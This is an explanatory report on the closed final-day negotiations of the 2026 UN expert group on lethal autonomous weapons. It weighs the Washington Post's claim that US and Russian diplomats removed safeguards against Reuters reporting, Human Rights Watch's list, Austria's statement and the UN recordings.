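# The closed final-day talks of the 2026 UN expert group on autonomous weapons

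## Autonomous weapons, the convention and its expert group

On Friday 4 September 2026, a group of government experts meeting at the United Nations in Geneva adopted a report on lethal autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets without a person's help. The report's core is a list of possible international rules that diplomats had been drafting since 2024. According to *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's summary of a Washington Post article, US and Russian diplomats spent nearly fifteen hours on the last day revising the draft behind closed doors and removed several safeguards. The group adopted the remaining text by consensus, which requires only that no state formally object.

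### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have never agreed on a single definition of autonomous weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) gives the common description of one as a weapon system that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Identifying means recognising possible targets, selecting means choosing one, and engaging means applying force to it.

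Navies have had one kind of autonomous weapon, the close-in weapon system, for decades. It is a fast-firing gun, usually on a ship, with its own radar. The crew switches it on when they expect an attack. The gun then detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles without a person selecting each target, because a missile may leave only seconds to react.

Critics worry less about such guns than about newer weapons. PAX's *Increasing Complexity* (2023) points out that existing defensive systems are in the same place as their users, who can see what is happening around them and switch the weapon off. These systems also react to something simple, a projectile in the sky. A drone that flies off to search a wide area for anything resembling a military vehicle has neither feature.

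Software that recommends targets to a person is not an autonomous weapon as long as a person decides on each attack, however much that person relies on the software. UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an explainer from the UN's disarmament office, gives the example of a computer-vision program that draws an operator's attention to objects in view but cannot act on them. InternetUA's *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the Post's article, describes a much larger case, in which the US military used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first day of its war with Iran.

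The September report contains a working definition, which the group calls a characterisation. Paragraph 25 defines an autonomous weapon system as at least one weapon and other technology "operating together". Together they must be able to identify, select and engage a target, with deadly effect and without intervention by a human operator. The group had argued for years over several of those words. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on the word "lethal", while most states wanted to drop it. The majority argued that lethality depends on how a weapon is used, and that the word might open a loophole for weapons that injure people or destroy objects. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three functions so that it would not cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting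 a target already includes identifying it. A provisional wording of November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, covered systems that "identify and/or select" a target. The group adopted the narrower wording, which requires both.

The word "capable" has the opposite effect. According to a machine-generated United Nations transcript of the last day's public session, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said for the record that what matters is what a weapon is able to do, not its designers' purpose or its main function. He also said that if personnel pick out one particular enemy formation, they have determined the targets themselves, but if they name a class of targets and the system decides which members to attack, it remains an autonomous weapon.

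Modern forces link many sensors, programs and weapons in networks, which makes it harder to distinguish a weapon system from targeting software. Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the newer phrase, "operating together", is looser, and that an analysis program might now count as part of a weapon system merely because it can feed data into an attack. States might then have to subject the program to the legal review that many of them must conduct for new weapons. The chair took the old and new phrases to mean the same thing.

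### The law and the convention

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict fight. Three of its rules recur throughout the debate. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what they feasibly can to check a target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

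All three call for judgement about a particular situation, which may change between the moment a person activates a weapon and the moment it fires. A lorry that was a lawful target at noon may have a crowd of civilians around it by one o'clock. Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) hold that the law therefore already implicitly requires a human to stay in control. The United States, according to Bruun and colleagues, regards control and judgement as useful guidance on how to comply with the law, not as legal requirements in themselves. A government that takes the American view has a reason to resist any sentence that presents human control as an existing duty.

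The talks took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty, with general provisions in the main text and restrictions on particular weapons in separate protocols. Each protocol binds only the states that accept it. The five existing protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. A binding CCW agreement on autonomous weapons would probably be the sixth protocol, and fourteen parties proposed a draft "Protocol VI" in 2023.

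The treaty calls its member states High Contracting Parties. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, in den Bosch's remarks to diplomats in New York in May 2025, gives their number as 128, including all the major military powers. He called that membership an important difference from some other weapons treaties. It is the main argument for working in the CCW, and also the reason the work is slow, since any one of those powers can block a decision.

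Others may attend as observers, including states outside the treaty, international organisations and civil society groups (Acheson, 2026, *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*). Observers speak in open meetings and submit papers. Three days before the last session began, for example, the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a legally binding instrument should contain. But observers have no part in the decision, and the parties can ask them to leave the room.

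### From the first talks to the 2023 mandate

Pressure to discuss autonomous weapons came from outside the CCW. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025) traces it to warnings by UN human rights investigators in 2010 and 2013, and to a 2012 call by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Brazil and France suggested a meeting of experts, and the CCW's parties agreed to it in 2013. The parties held informal meetings from 2014 to 2016, then set up the Group of Governmental Experts, a formal body open to all of them, which began work in 2017. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, which negotiate on behalf of their governments.

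In 2019 the group adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm that IHL applies to autonomous weapons as it does to all others, and that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. The states could not agree on whether the world needed a treaty, a political declaration or only a clearer account of existing law, and the principles left that question open.

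The group's May 2023 report was more detailed. The group concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or otherwise unable to comply with IHL, and that where necessary they should limit the types of targets and the duration, area and scale of an operation. The later drafts included both the prohibition and the limits.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group its first three-year mandate, which was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", "without prejudging its nature". Each phrase leaves a disagreement unresolved. "Elements" are building blocks, so the group would not be writing the instrument itself. "Instrument" could mean a treaty or a political declaration, and "without prejudging its nature" kept that choice open. The parties wanted a report by their Seventh Review Conference, the periodic high-level meeting due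 in late 2026, and preferably a finished text before the end of 2025, a date the group missed. The group had ten days of formal meetings a year, thirty in all, with informal consultations in between.

### The chair's rolling text

In den Bosch, who represents the Netherlands at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, chaired the group throughout the mandate. In 2024 he gave delegations a draft set of elements built from their proposals. It became known as the "rolling text" because he revised it as the talks went on. He called it his "best guess" at what elements for a future instrument could look like. It had five parts: the characterisation; the application of IHL; prohibitions and regulations; further measures such as testing and legal review; and responsibility and accountability.

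The third part has two tiers. The first prohibits autonomous weapons that nobody can use in compliance with IHL, and the second permits all others, subject to limits and requirements. In the 18 December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) (LAWS is short for lethal autonomous weapon systems), the first tier covers weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or of a nature to cause unnecessary suffering, and weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Under the second tier, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. To ensure it, states should keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, restrict its targets, area, running time and number of attacks, stop it from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention, and make sure someone can deactivate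 it in time.

The first tier would forbid the use of a drone swarm whose operators cannot foresee what it will strike. A single drone that hunts tanks within a marked area for one hour would fall under the second tier, and its users would have to observe the kinds of restraint on the list. Since the first tier mostly forbids what IHL already forbids, much of what a new instrument could add lay in the second. The second tier's wording was also softer. In the December text, certain uses are "prohibited", but states "should" take most of the control measures.

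That version opens with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a sentence could sit in the rolling text for two years without any government having finally accepted it. The UNODA page for the meeting lists a further version of 5 June 2026 and then two drafts of the final report, dated 7 July and 3 September. The chair carried the elements over into these drafts, but the safeguards that disappeared on the last day of the September talks were still only proposals.

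### A report that bound nobody

The September report was not a treaty and created no legal obligations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session of 3 September, when governments were finishing the report, France reminds the other delegations that they have no mandate to negotiate a treaty, and Portugal says that they are not codifying or developing international law. The report ends with two recommendations, presented by in den Bosch the following week, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting. They are that the Review Conference should consider and endorse the elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and that it should decide by consensus how the work would continue.

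Delegations spent fifteen hours on the wording mainly because the list could become the first draft of something binding. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was already a "sufficient basis for negotiations" (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Russia and the United States, among others, opposed new binding rules and held that existing law suffices (Le Poidevin, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, March 2026). If talks on a protocol did begin within the CCW, a provision on the agreed list would start with a record of nobody having objected to it. Supporters of a missing provision would have to win over every state that had wanted it out. They could still get it added, because the report leaves later talks free to depart from the list.

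A text without legal force can also influence how lawyers read existing law. If 128 states let a sentence pass saying that armed forces "must" do something, others may later cite it as evidence of an existing duty. Türkiye saw this risk, and on the last day its delegate put on record that the paragraphs with "must" reflect only the obligations each state already has. The delegate added that accepting them did not mean acknowledging settled customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states regardless of which treaties they have joined.

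In November the Review Conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but not to open treaty negotiations, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The elements may still be used elsewhere. Blanchard and Goussac advised states that want an instrument on autonomous weapons, in whatever forum, to build on the rolling text. States have gone outside the CCW before, to write the treaties against anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A group that did so again could restore any provisions it wanted from an earlier draft, though probably without the participation of the military powers whose objections had removed them.

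## What The Washington Post and other reporters found

On 26 September 2026, three weeks after the expert group had finished, The Washington Post published its account of the group's last day under the headline "How the U.S. and Russia weakened a global effort to regulate killer AI". This section takes the Post's claims from summaries that other outlets published the next day, not from the Post's own page. The fullest summary in English, *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) from the Ukrainian news site NV, quotes several of the Post's sentences.

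### The Post's account of the last day

According to the Post, the changes came in a closed session, when the UN cameras were off and civil society observers had left the room on request. In the passage that NV quotes, US and Russian diplomats "hammered away at the document" over "the roughly 15 hours". IANS's paraphrase says they spent nearly fifteen hours revising it, which suggests that the two delegations were editing the whole time. The quoted wording also allows a more ordinary reading, that the talks lasted about fifteen hours, many delegations argued over the text, and these two kept asking for changes. The figure can be checked against the UN's own recordings.

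The Post put the two legal teams at about ten lawyers each, but the summaries differ on what it compared them with. IANS wrote that many other countries had sent roughly half as many legal experts. NV compares the ten lawyers with "the diplomatic presence of other delegations", meaning everyone they sent. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, makes the same comparison as NV, so it is probably the Post's own. This comparison also implies a wider gap, since if a typical delegation had five or six people in all, perhaps one or two were lawyers.

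The Post wrote that the changes came so fast that smaller delegations "were left dizzied". One of its unnamed sources called the process death by a thousand paper cuts, a remark that InternetUA carries in Ukrainian translation. The phrase suggests many small edits, each hard to refuse on its own, rather than one dramatic deletion. Team size matters in that kind of negotiation because someone has to work out what a changed word would do to the rest of the paragraph, perhaps ask the capital for instructions, and decide whether to object, all while the room moves on to the next change. A delegation with one lawyer cannot divide that work as a team of ten can, and at two in the morning there may be nobody in the capital to ask.

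NV and IANS agree on what the Post said the two countries had removed:

- language requiring autonomous weapons to function in a "predictable" and "reliable" manner;
- a clause obliging users to take ethical considerations into account;
- a provision requiring humans to check military targets identified by AI before a strike.

In ordinary usage, predictability means that users can foresee what a weapon will do in given circumstances, and reliability means that it keeps doing it without failing. The provision on checking targets is harder to interpret, and neither outlet quotes its wording. Taken literally, it would have largely forbidden autonomous weapons, since a weapon that waits for a person to check each target is not autonomous. It may have required something narrower, such as a person approving a list or class of targets before launch.

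"Removed" is also shorthand. Under the consensus rule, a delegation could refuse to accept the report while a sentence stayed in, but it could not delete the sentence from the chair's draft itself. The other delegations then had to decide whether keeping the sentence was worth losing the report.

### What the Post's sources could know

The Post relied on three people familiar with the closed discussions and on documents it had reviewed. "Familiar with" could describe a diplomat who was there all night or someone whom that diplomat briefed the next morning. Observers were outside, so first-hand knowledge could come only from delegations, the chair's team or UN staff. Most governments at the meeting supported the draft, so a diplomat who wanted to talk about the deletions was more likely to come from a country that regretted them. If all three sources came from such countries, their account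 could still be accurate, but they may share the same view of the night and leave out the same things, such as concessions the United States or Russia made in return.

Such sources are fairly strong on procedure. A person in the room knows when the session began and ended, whether the cameras were on, roughly how many people sat behind each country's nameplate, and who asked for what. Three people could still be wrong about a number, but they are unlikely to be wrong about whether the United States spent the evening asking for deletions. The documents are stronger evidence on wording, because two successive drafts show whether a phrase was removed. They do not show who wanted it removed unless they mark each proposal with the country that made it.

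The Post also quoted two campaigners by name. Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms at Human Rights Watch, said that State Department diplomats, Pentagon representatives and lawyers led the US team, and that they were "prepared to defend U.S. military autonomy". Her organisation was well placed to know who was on the team, because observers could see the delegations during the open meetings, but her account of what the team was prepared to do is an interpretation. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said that the two countries could block progress that the vast majority of states wanted. Her statement describes the consensus rule accurately, but it is not evidence of what happened in the closed talks.

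The State Department, the Russian Foreign Ministry and the United Nations did not respond to the paper's questions. The article therefore has no account of the night from either government it blames or from the UN, which hosted the meeting.

This kind of sourcing is weakest on the reasons for the deletions. The Post reported the deletions alongside a change in US policy, which Tan summarises. A 2023 Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons contains several provisions similar to the deleted ones, including one on human judgement in checking such systems. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published one by late September, so the US delegation was negotiating while its own government's rules were unsettled. The administration may have wanted such safeguards removed everywhere, or its lawyers may have been unwilling to accept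 any fixed wording before they knew what the new directive would require. A witness in Geneva would have seen the same objections in either case, and could have known which explanation was right only by seeing the delegation's instructions.

### Acting together, or in the same direction

In the passages that the summaries quote or paraphrase, the Post wrote that the United States and Russia had each deployed a team of lawyers and that both were in effect trying to weaken global rules. The passages do not mention a joint proposal, a private meeting between the two delegations or an agreement to divide the work. They also do not specify which country sought which deletions, so each may have wanted a different provision removed and cared little about the rest.

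Witnesses would have had trouble telling coordination from coincidence. If the US delegate proposed deleting a sentence and the Russian delegate supported the proposal minutes later, witnesses couldn't tell whether the two had agreed on it beforehand or the Russian delegate simply liked the idea. Showing coordination would take evidence from outside the room, such as messages between the delegations or a text they had drafted together.

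Some retellings went further than these facts allow. InternetUA claimed in its headline that Russia and the United States were "jointly" sabotaging a convention. ifeng's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese compilation, cites an analysis by South Korea's East Asia Institute whose title refers to US-Russian cooperation in obstructing regulation. But according to ifeng, the institute attributes the two countries' positions to separate motives: the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI, and Russia's distrust of Western-led multilateral norms. The institute adds that both countries are nuclear powers with permanent seats on the Security Council, and so have a similar position in arms control. Two governments with those views could seek the same deletions without discussing them.

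### Seven articles with one set of sources

At least seven outlets carried the Post's claims on 27 September, in English, Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian. Besides the five already named, they included IBTimes UK (*US and Russia Quietly Strip Ethics and Human Review Safeguards*, 2026) and Rossiyskaya Gazeta (*WP: РФ и США исключили ряд пунктов из проекта контроля за военным ИИ*, 2026). All seven depend on the same three people and the same documents for what happened in the closed session, so they should count as one report on it.

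Rossiyskaya Gazeta, which the Russian government owns, cited the Post's sources in reporting that Moscow and Washington had removed the provisions on ethics, predictability and human rechecking of targets. The report is not an official admission, since a newspaper can relay a foreign story without anyone at the Foreign Ministry approving it.

Some outlets also changed the story when they repeated it. InternetUA wrote that the two countries were seeking to remove provisions from an international treaty, but the group's report was not a treaty. IANS usefully added Human Rights Watch's list of deletions and kept it separate from the Post's.

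### What Reuters reported before the outcome

Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters on Friday 4 September that most countries at the meeting supported the draft but that the United States and Russia had proposed late changes and deletions. Reuters learned of the changes from two diplomatic sources of its own. Defense News had the story online by about 5:30 p.m. Geneva time that day, hours before the adoption.

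One of the sources told Le Poidevin that the "window is getting smaller" for an agreement. The other warned that time might run out, and that key provisions states had discussed for several years could be dropped. These remarks have a value that the Post's later account lacks, because Reuters's sources described the pressure before they knew its result. People who describe a negotiation three weeks afterwards know which provisions were lost, and may remember the whole day as leading up to that loss.

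In the same story, a senior diplomat said that the US position had hardened over the previous six months and that Washington now favoured something closer to guidelines than to a binding treaty. Two diplomats said that Washington had formally approached at least six countries to ask them to back its position on the draft. So the American effort began before the closed talks, and part of it was persuading other governments. One of the diplomats saw the approaches as a sign that the United States was trying to reach consensus, which is a more charitable reading than the Post's. A government that wanted the talks to fail could have objected at the end without lobbying anybody.

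Le Poidevin named Russia, India and Türkiye as supporters of the American position. If that is right, more than two countries were opposing the rest, and some of the deletions may have had support from delegations that the Post's summaries do not mention. Delegations still disagreed that day on points including the word "lethality" and the section on human judgement and control.

Reuters therefore supports the Post's main claim, that the two countries sought late deletions from a draft with majority support. It does not confirm the fifteen hours, the number of lawyers or the list of deleted provisions. The two outlets may also share sources, since both kept theirs anonymous and a diplomat who spoke to Reuters on 4 September could have spoken to the Post later in the month. Reuters, like the Post, did not get either government's side. The Russian mission in Geneva did not comment, and the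 US mission did not immediately respond.

### The weekend of the adoption

The meeting ran past midnight, so the first reports dated the agreement to Saturday 5 September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva* called the agreement a significant step after more than a decade of talks. The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026) reported that the Dutch government considered it a breakthrough. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) mentioned intense overnight negotiations but did not say what concessions states had made.

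According to several of these reports, 128 countries agreed on the text. That figure is the convention's whole membership, not the number of governments that spoke in favour. Outsiders could also do little to judge the result that weekend because the text was not yet public, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted.

Campaigners were already blaming the same countries. Van Rooijen accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to AFP. Lex International, a philanthropic group in Geneva, listed India and Israel alongside them as key opponents of treaty negotiations. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reported that campaigners said the pressure had gone on "through the week" and complained that the text did not go far enough on weapons designed to strike people directly. The effort may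 therefore have begun earlier than the Post's focus on a single day suggests, even if the deletions came at the end.

Human Rights Watch published the first detailed list of losses on Monday 7 September, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The list only partly overlaps with the Post's. Human Rights Watch blamed "certain states, including Russia and the United States", a wider group than the two states the Post named. It called the report significantly watered down, but still thought it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

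| Reported change | The Post | Human Rights Watch |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability removed | Yes | Yes |
| Ethical considerations removed | Yes | Yes |
| Human check of AI-identified targets removed | Yes | Not listed |
| Explainability and traceability removed | Not in the summaries | Yes |
| Design and development removed | Not in the summaries | Yes |
| International law narrowed to IHL | Not in the summaries | Yes |

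Explainability and traceability concern whether people can later work out how a system reached a decision and who was responsible for it. In a statement dated 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) had asked delegations to preserve both, along with predictability and reliability, and had welcomed a reference to "applicable international law, in particular IHL". The draft it was commenting on therefore still contained those passages, which supports the claim that they were removed late.

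Both lists include ethics, predictability and reliability, so the Post's claims about those deletions do not depend on its unnamed sources alone. Its claim that a check on AI-identified targets was deleted has no such support, although IANS put that claim in its opening sentence. Human Rights Watch campaigns for human control over weapons and would have had strong reason to protest such a deletion. It may have counted the provision under another heading, or the Post's sources may have described a less specific sentence in stronger terms. The provision could also have been a proposal that circulated only among delegations and that observers might never have seen.

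## What the UN recordings show about the last days

The UN webcast the expert group's formal meetings live and kept the recordings online. They allow a partial check of the Post's account, including its claim that the last closed talks took about fifteen hours. The timetable below combines UNODA's list of recordings with machine-generated transcripts and the UN's room bookings. A session is "public" if the UN webcast it and "closed" if it did not.

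| When | Main business | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 31 August, morning and afternoon | Opening; paragraph 25, the characterisation | Public |
| Tuesday 1 September, morning and afternoon | Paragraph 25, then the role of humans | Public |
| Tuesday evening | Informal consultation, planned on Monday | Closed, if it took place |
| Wednesday 2 September, morning and afternoon | Other paragraphs, including legal reviews and testing | Public |
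| Wednesday evening | Paragraphs on the role of humans | Closed |
| Thursday 3 September, morning and afternoon | Revised draft, first reactions, first reading | Public |
| Thursday evening | Paragraphs 34 to 37 | Closed |
| Friday 4 September, morning | No formal session | Closed, if delegates met |
| Friday, 13:00 to 18:00 | Two smaller rooms booked for the group | Closed |
| Friday, probably soon after 18:00 | Statements for the record, about nine minutes | Public |
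| Friday, 19:30, to early Saturday | Last changes and adoption, Room 3 | Closed |

### Closed evenings before the last day

In den Bosch told delegates on Monday that they had the room for only 30 more hours, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the opening meeting. That equals two three-hour meetings a day for five days. The United Nations' *Session Program* (2026) lists one such meeting on Wednesday from 10:00 to 13:00. He planned to circulate a revised draft midweek and expected to hold informal consultations on Tuesday and Thursday evenings.

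The plan therefore included some closed work from the start, and delegations were used to it. In den Bosch had held five informal rounds with them in June and August, and a separate round with observers on 24 June. Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, called a joint online meeting of governments and observers in May 2025 a welcome change, because earlier consultations under the mandate had kept the two groups apart.

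The United Nations' *6th Meeting* (2026) lists Wednesday's afternoon meeting at just under 50 minutes. During it, the chair reminded delegates that they had an "evening program". The next morning he told them that paragraph 35 of his new draft reflected the previous evening's exchanges. So at least one closed discussion had influenced the text before anyone saw the revised draft.

He circulated that draft on Thursday morning, suspended the meeting so that delegates could read it, and reopened at 12:30, warning that they had "a day and a half left". They would go through most of the draft in public that afternoon. He held back paragraph 25, which he was still working on, and paragraphs 34 to 37, on the role of humans. Many delegations had told him that those four paragraphs were a package, so a change to one could upset agreement on the others. According to the United Nations transcript, he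 thought "an informal mode" was a better way to settle them and set them aside for that evening. He announced this before the US or Russian delegate had spoken that day, though either could have privately asked him to do it.

Some text was also cut outside the closed talks. The chair announced in the same public meeting that he had removed the old paragraph 34 himself, because some delegations would not accept "shall" and others would have found "should" too weak.

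### Nine public minutes on Friday

The transcript of the short public session is undated, but the session probably took place on Friday 4 September. UNODA lists only one formal meeting for that day, in the afternoon. The chair spoke of adopting paragraph 25 "later this evening", and Türkiye's delegate hoped for consensus on the whole report "later tonight".

Before that session the organisers had reserved at least two smaller rooms. United Nations timetables for that day list bookings for Room XV from 13:00 to 14:45 and a Concordia room from 13:45 to 18:00. The United Nations' *GGE on LAWS* (2026) gives the number 40 for Room XV, apparently its capacity. A room that size could not hold delegations from 128 countries, so it would have suited a drafting group of the governments most concerned. The bookings overlap for an hour, and if different groups met in the two rooms during that time, a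 delegation with one lawyer had to choose between them. The timetables do not show whether the rooms were used or who attended.

The delegates then returned to a formal session, where the chair read his understanding of paragraph 25 into the record. Türkiye followed with its reservations about the legal effect of the text. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate explained that she had prepared the statement to deliver when the group adopted the report, but that "this will not be possible". The chair then suspended the meeting and asked the High Contracting Parties to reconvene in Room 3 at 19:30 "to finalise and adopt" the report.

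Türkiye's paragraph numbers suggest that the text had already become shorter. On Wednesday Mexico's delegate had discussed legal reviews of weapons under paragraph 39. The chair's deletion of the old paragraph 34 should have moved them to 38, but on Friday Türkiye found them in 37. Another paragraph before them was probably cut or merged with its neighbour between Thursday morning and the end of Friday afternoon. If so, some of the late cuts came before the evening session in Room 3.

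### The shortened recording and the limits of the transcripts

According to a notice above the transcript of Friday's session, the recording once ran for 3 hours 14 minutes and now runs for nine minutes. The transcript suggests that the missing time did not contain the closed talks. Software made it from the longer version but produced only about 1,100 words, roughly nine minutes of speech. Three hours of argument would have produced far more, unless the UN also cut the text.

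The cut alone is not evidence of anything improper, and an ordinary explanation fits better. The recording may have started at 15:00, the usual time for an afternoon meeting, and kept running with nothing to record while delegates talked elsewhere. In that case it would have ended at 18:14, soon after the chair suspended the meeting. The UN also shortened its recording of Monday's opening, from 3 hours 24 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. Short public meetings were not unusual for this group either. UN Web TV's *10th Meeting* (2026), the recording of the last meeting of the March session, lasts about 50 minutes, although the slot was three hours.

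The UN does not treat the transcripts as official records, and in den Bosch told delegates on Monday that UN staff had not checked them. Many of the errors are easy to spot, such as "power 34" for "para 34", but others could mislead. In the transcript of a presentation the following week, the chair appears to describe a requirement of "controlling human judgment". He almost certainly said "control and human judgment", the phrase Türkiye's delegate used on Friday. When a delegate speaks a language other than English, the software transcribes an interpreter's version, which can add further errors. The transcripts are good evidence of who spoke and what they generally wanted, but weaker evidence of exact words and paragraph numbers, including the numbers behind the inference about the missing paragraph.

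### Stopping the clock

Friday was the last day of the group's final session, so the group could not leave unfinished work for a later one. When diplomats face such a deadline, the chair customarily "stops the clock", and everyone treats the official day as continuing, whatever the actual time. In den Bosch also suspended the afternoon meeting without closing it, so the evening talks were formally part of the same meeting.

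This explains why in den Bosch later told the convention's parties that the group had adopted the report on Friday 4 September, although the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch. The first press reports gave the date as 5 September.

Stopping the clock also affected the bargaining. The group had no agreed report at 18:00 on Friday, and without the extra hours it might have finished three years of work without one. But delegations that wanted deletions also had more time to press for them. The talks had no new closing time, so they could continue until the remaining governments agreed or gave up.

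### Checking the fifteen hours

The public recordings do not include the adoption, so they do not show exactly when the talks ended. The Post's figure of fifteen hours cannot be counted from the start of the Room 3 session at 19:30, because the talks would then have ended at 10:30 on Saturday morning, too late to be called the early hours. The figure must therefore include work from earlier on Friday, or even from Thursday.

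Fifteen hours would end at 01:00 on Saturday if counted from 10:00 on Friday, when a morning meeting would normally begin, or at 04:00 if counted from 13:00, the time of the first known room booking. Both times fit Human Rights Watch's description, but both counts include breaks, such as the gap of about an hour and a quarter before the evening session.

Delegates could have worked for fifteen hours if they met informally from 10:00 to 13:00, used the afternoon bookings until 18:00 and then negotiated from 19:30 to 02:30, but the records do not confirm the morning meeting or the finishing time. The better-documented sessions add up to about nine and a half hours, with five hours of afternoon bookings and an evening session of at least four and a half hours if it ran past midnight.

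The summaries of the Post's article also differ on the period. IANS places nearly fifteen hours of revision on the final day. Yu (2026), in *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards' from UN*, a report for the South Korean broadcaster SBS, refers to "the final 15 hours" of the negotiations. Yu's wording could include Thursday evening's closed session, in which case fewer of those hours would have fallen on Friday.

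The final stretch of talks could therefore plausibly have lasted fifteen hours, almost all of it closed. The public recording includes only about nine minutes of Friday's work. It is much less plausible that US and Russian diplomats spent fifteen hours editing. The group also had to settle paragraph 25, on which China, Israel, the United Kingdom and many others had been proposing wording since Monday, and delegates must have spent some of the time waiting, eating or talking in corridors.

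### Austria's complaint about last-minute changes

Austria gave the clearest on-record support for the Post's account the following week, when the preparatory committee for the Review Conference discussed the report. Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below the country's expectations, with "important paragraphs deleted". The delegate also complained of "many partly fundamental changes" to a text that had taken three years, "brought to the table by a few delegations at last minute", according to the United Nations transcript.

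Austria's statement is valuable because Austria was a party to the talks and spoke under its own name. Its delegate spoke almost three weeks before the Post's article appeared, so could not have been repeating it. Other governments that had been in the room could also hear the complaint and answer it. The statement confirms three parts of the Post's story: the changes came late, some were fundamental, and only a few delegations proposed them.

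Austria did not name those delegations or list the changes. "Last minute" could mean Friday night, but a delegate looking back on three years of talks might also mean the whole last week. Austria wanted negotiations on a binding protocol, so it had a reason to stress what the text had lost. But it also had a reason not to exaggerate, because it was asking the others to base a treaty on the same report, and it described the agreed elements as solid. Reuters named the delegations as the United States and Russia in a story on 4 September.

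In den Bosch presented the same process more favourably. He told the committee that he had tried to work transparently and inclusively, and that every delegation felt it had made difficult concessions. He did not mention a late wave of changes. Both accounts can be true, because a few governments can demand most of the late changes while every delegation gives something up to save the report. A chair presenting three years' work would naturally emphasise the shared effort.

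### Why diplomats close the room

Tuesday's public debate on paragraph 25 shows that governments can draft in the open, but also why a chair might want them to stop doing so. Delegates worked from the chair's wording and commented on small parts of it. They discussed whether a weapon should fall outside the definition when a person had chosen the specific target. Brazil and others thought that the person should also have decided something about the attack itself. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, the United Kingdom suggested adding the circumstances of the engagement, and the United States suggested adding its timing. Singapore objected that nobody can determine in advance what the weather or an enemy will do, and proposed that personnel take the "anticipated circumstances" into account. South Korea supported this compromise minutes later.

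Governments also made concessions on camera. Denmark disliked the words "with lethal force" but said it would accept them to reach consensus. But discussion of that paragraph had begun on Monday, and the chair was still working on it on Thursday, with more than twenty others to finish.

Informal talks can be faster because delegates interrupt each other, skip the courtesies and test a phrase without committing their governments to it. A diplomat may offer to drop one demand if another country drops a different one, and withdraw the offer if that country refuses. On a webcast, the offer would become a public position that opponents could quote and ministers might have to defend. The case for informal talks is strongest for a linked package such as paragraphs 34 to 37, where a country may accept a sentence in one paragraph only in return for a concession in another.

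Closed drafting is common elsewhere in disarmament, but it does not guarantee a substantive agreement. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) describes talks in August on strengthening the biological weapons treaty. Delegates spent much of their time in informal small groups, and the talks ended with only a brief procedural report.

The chair also had little freedom to insist on open talks, because refusing to close them might have prevented the meeting altogether. On Monday Russia accepted the rules of procedure only on the understanding that outside organisations would not politicise the work or accuse member states. If they did, its delegate warned, the decision confirming the rules would lose its force. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*, published by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the convention, describes earlier meetings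 at which some states blocked observers, refused to confirm the rules or insisted on meeting informally.

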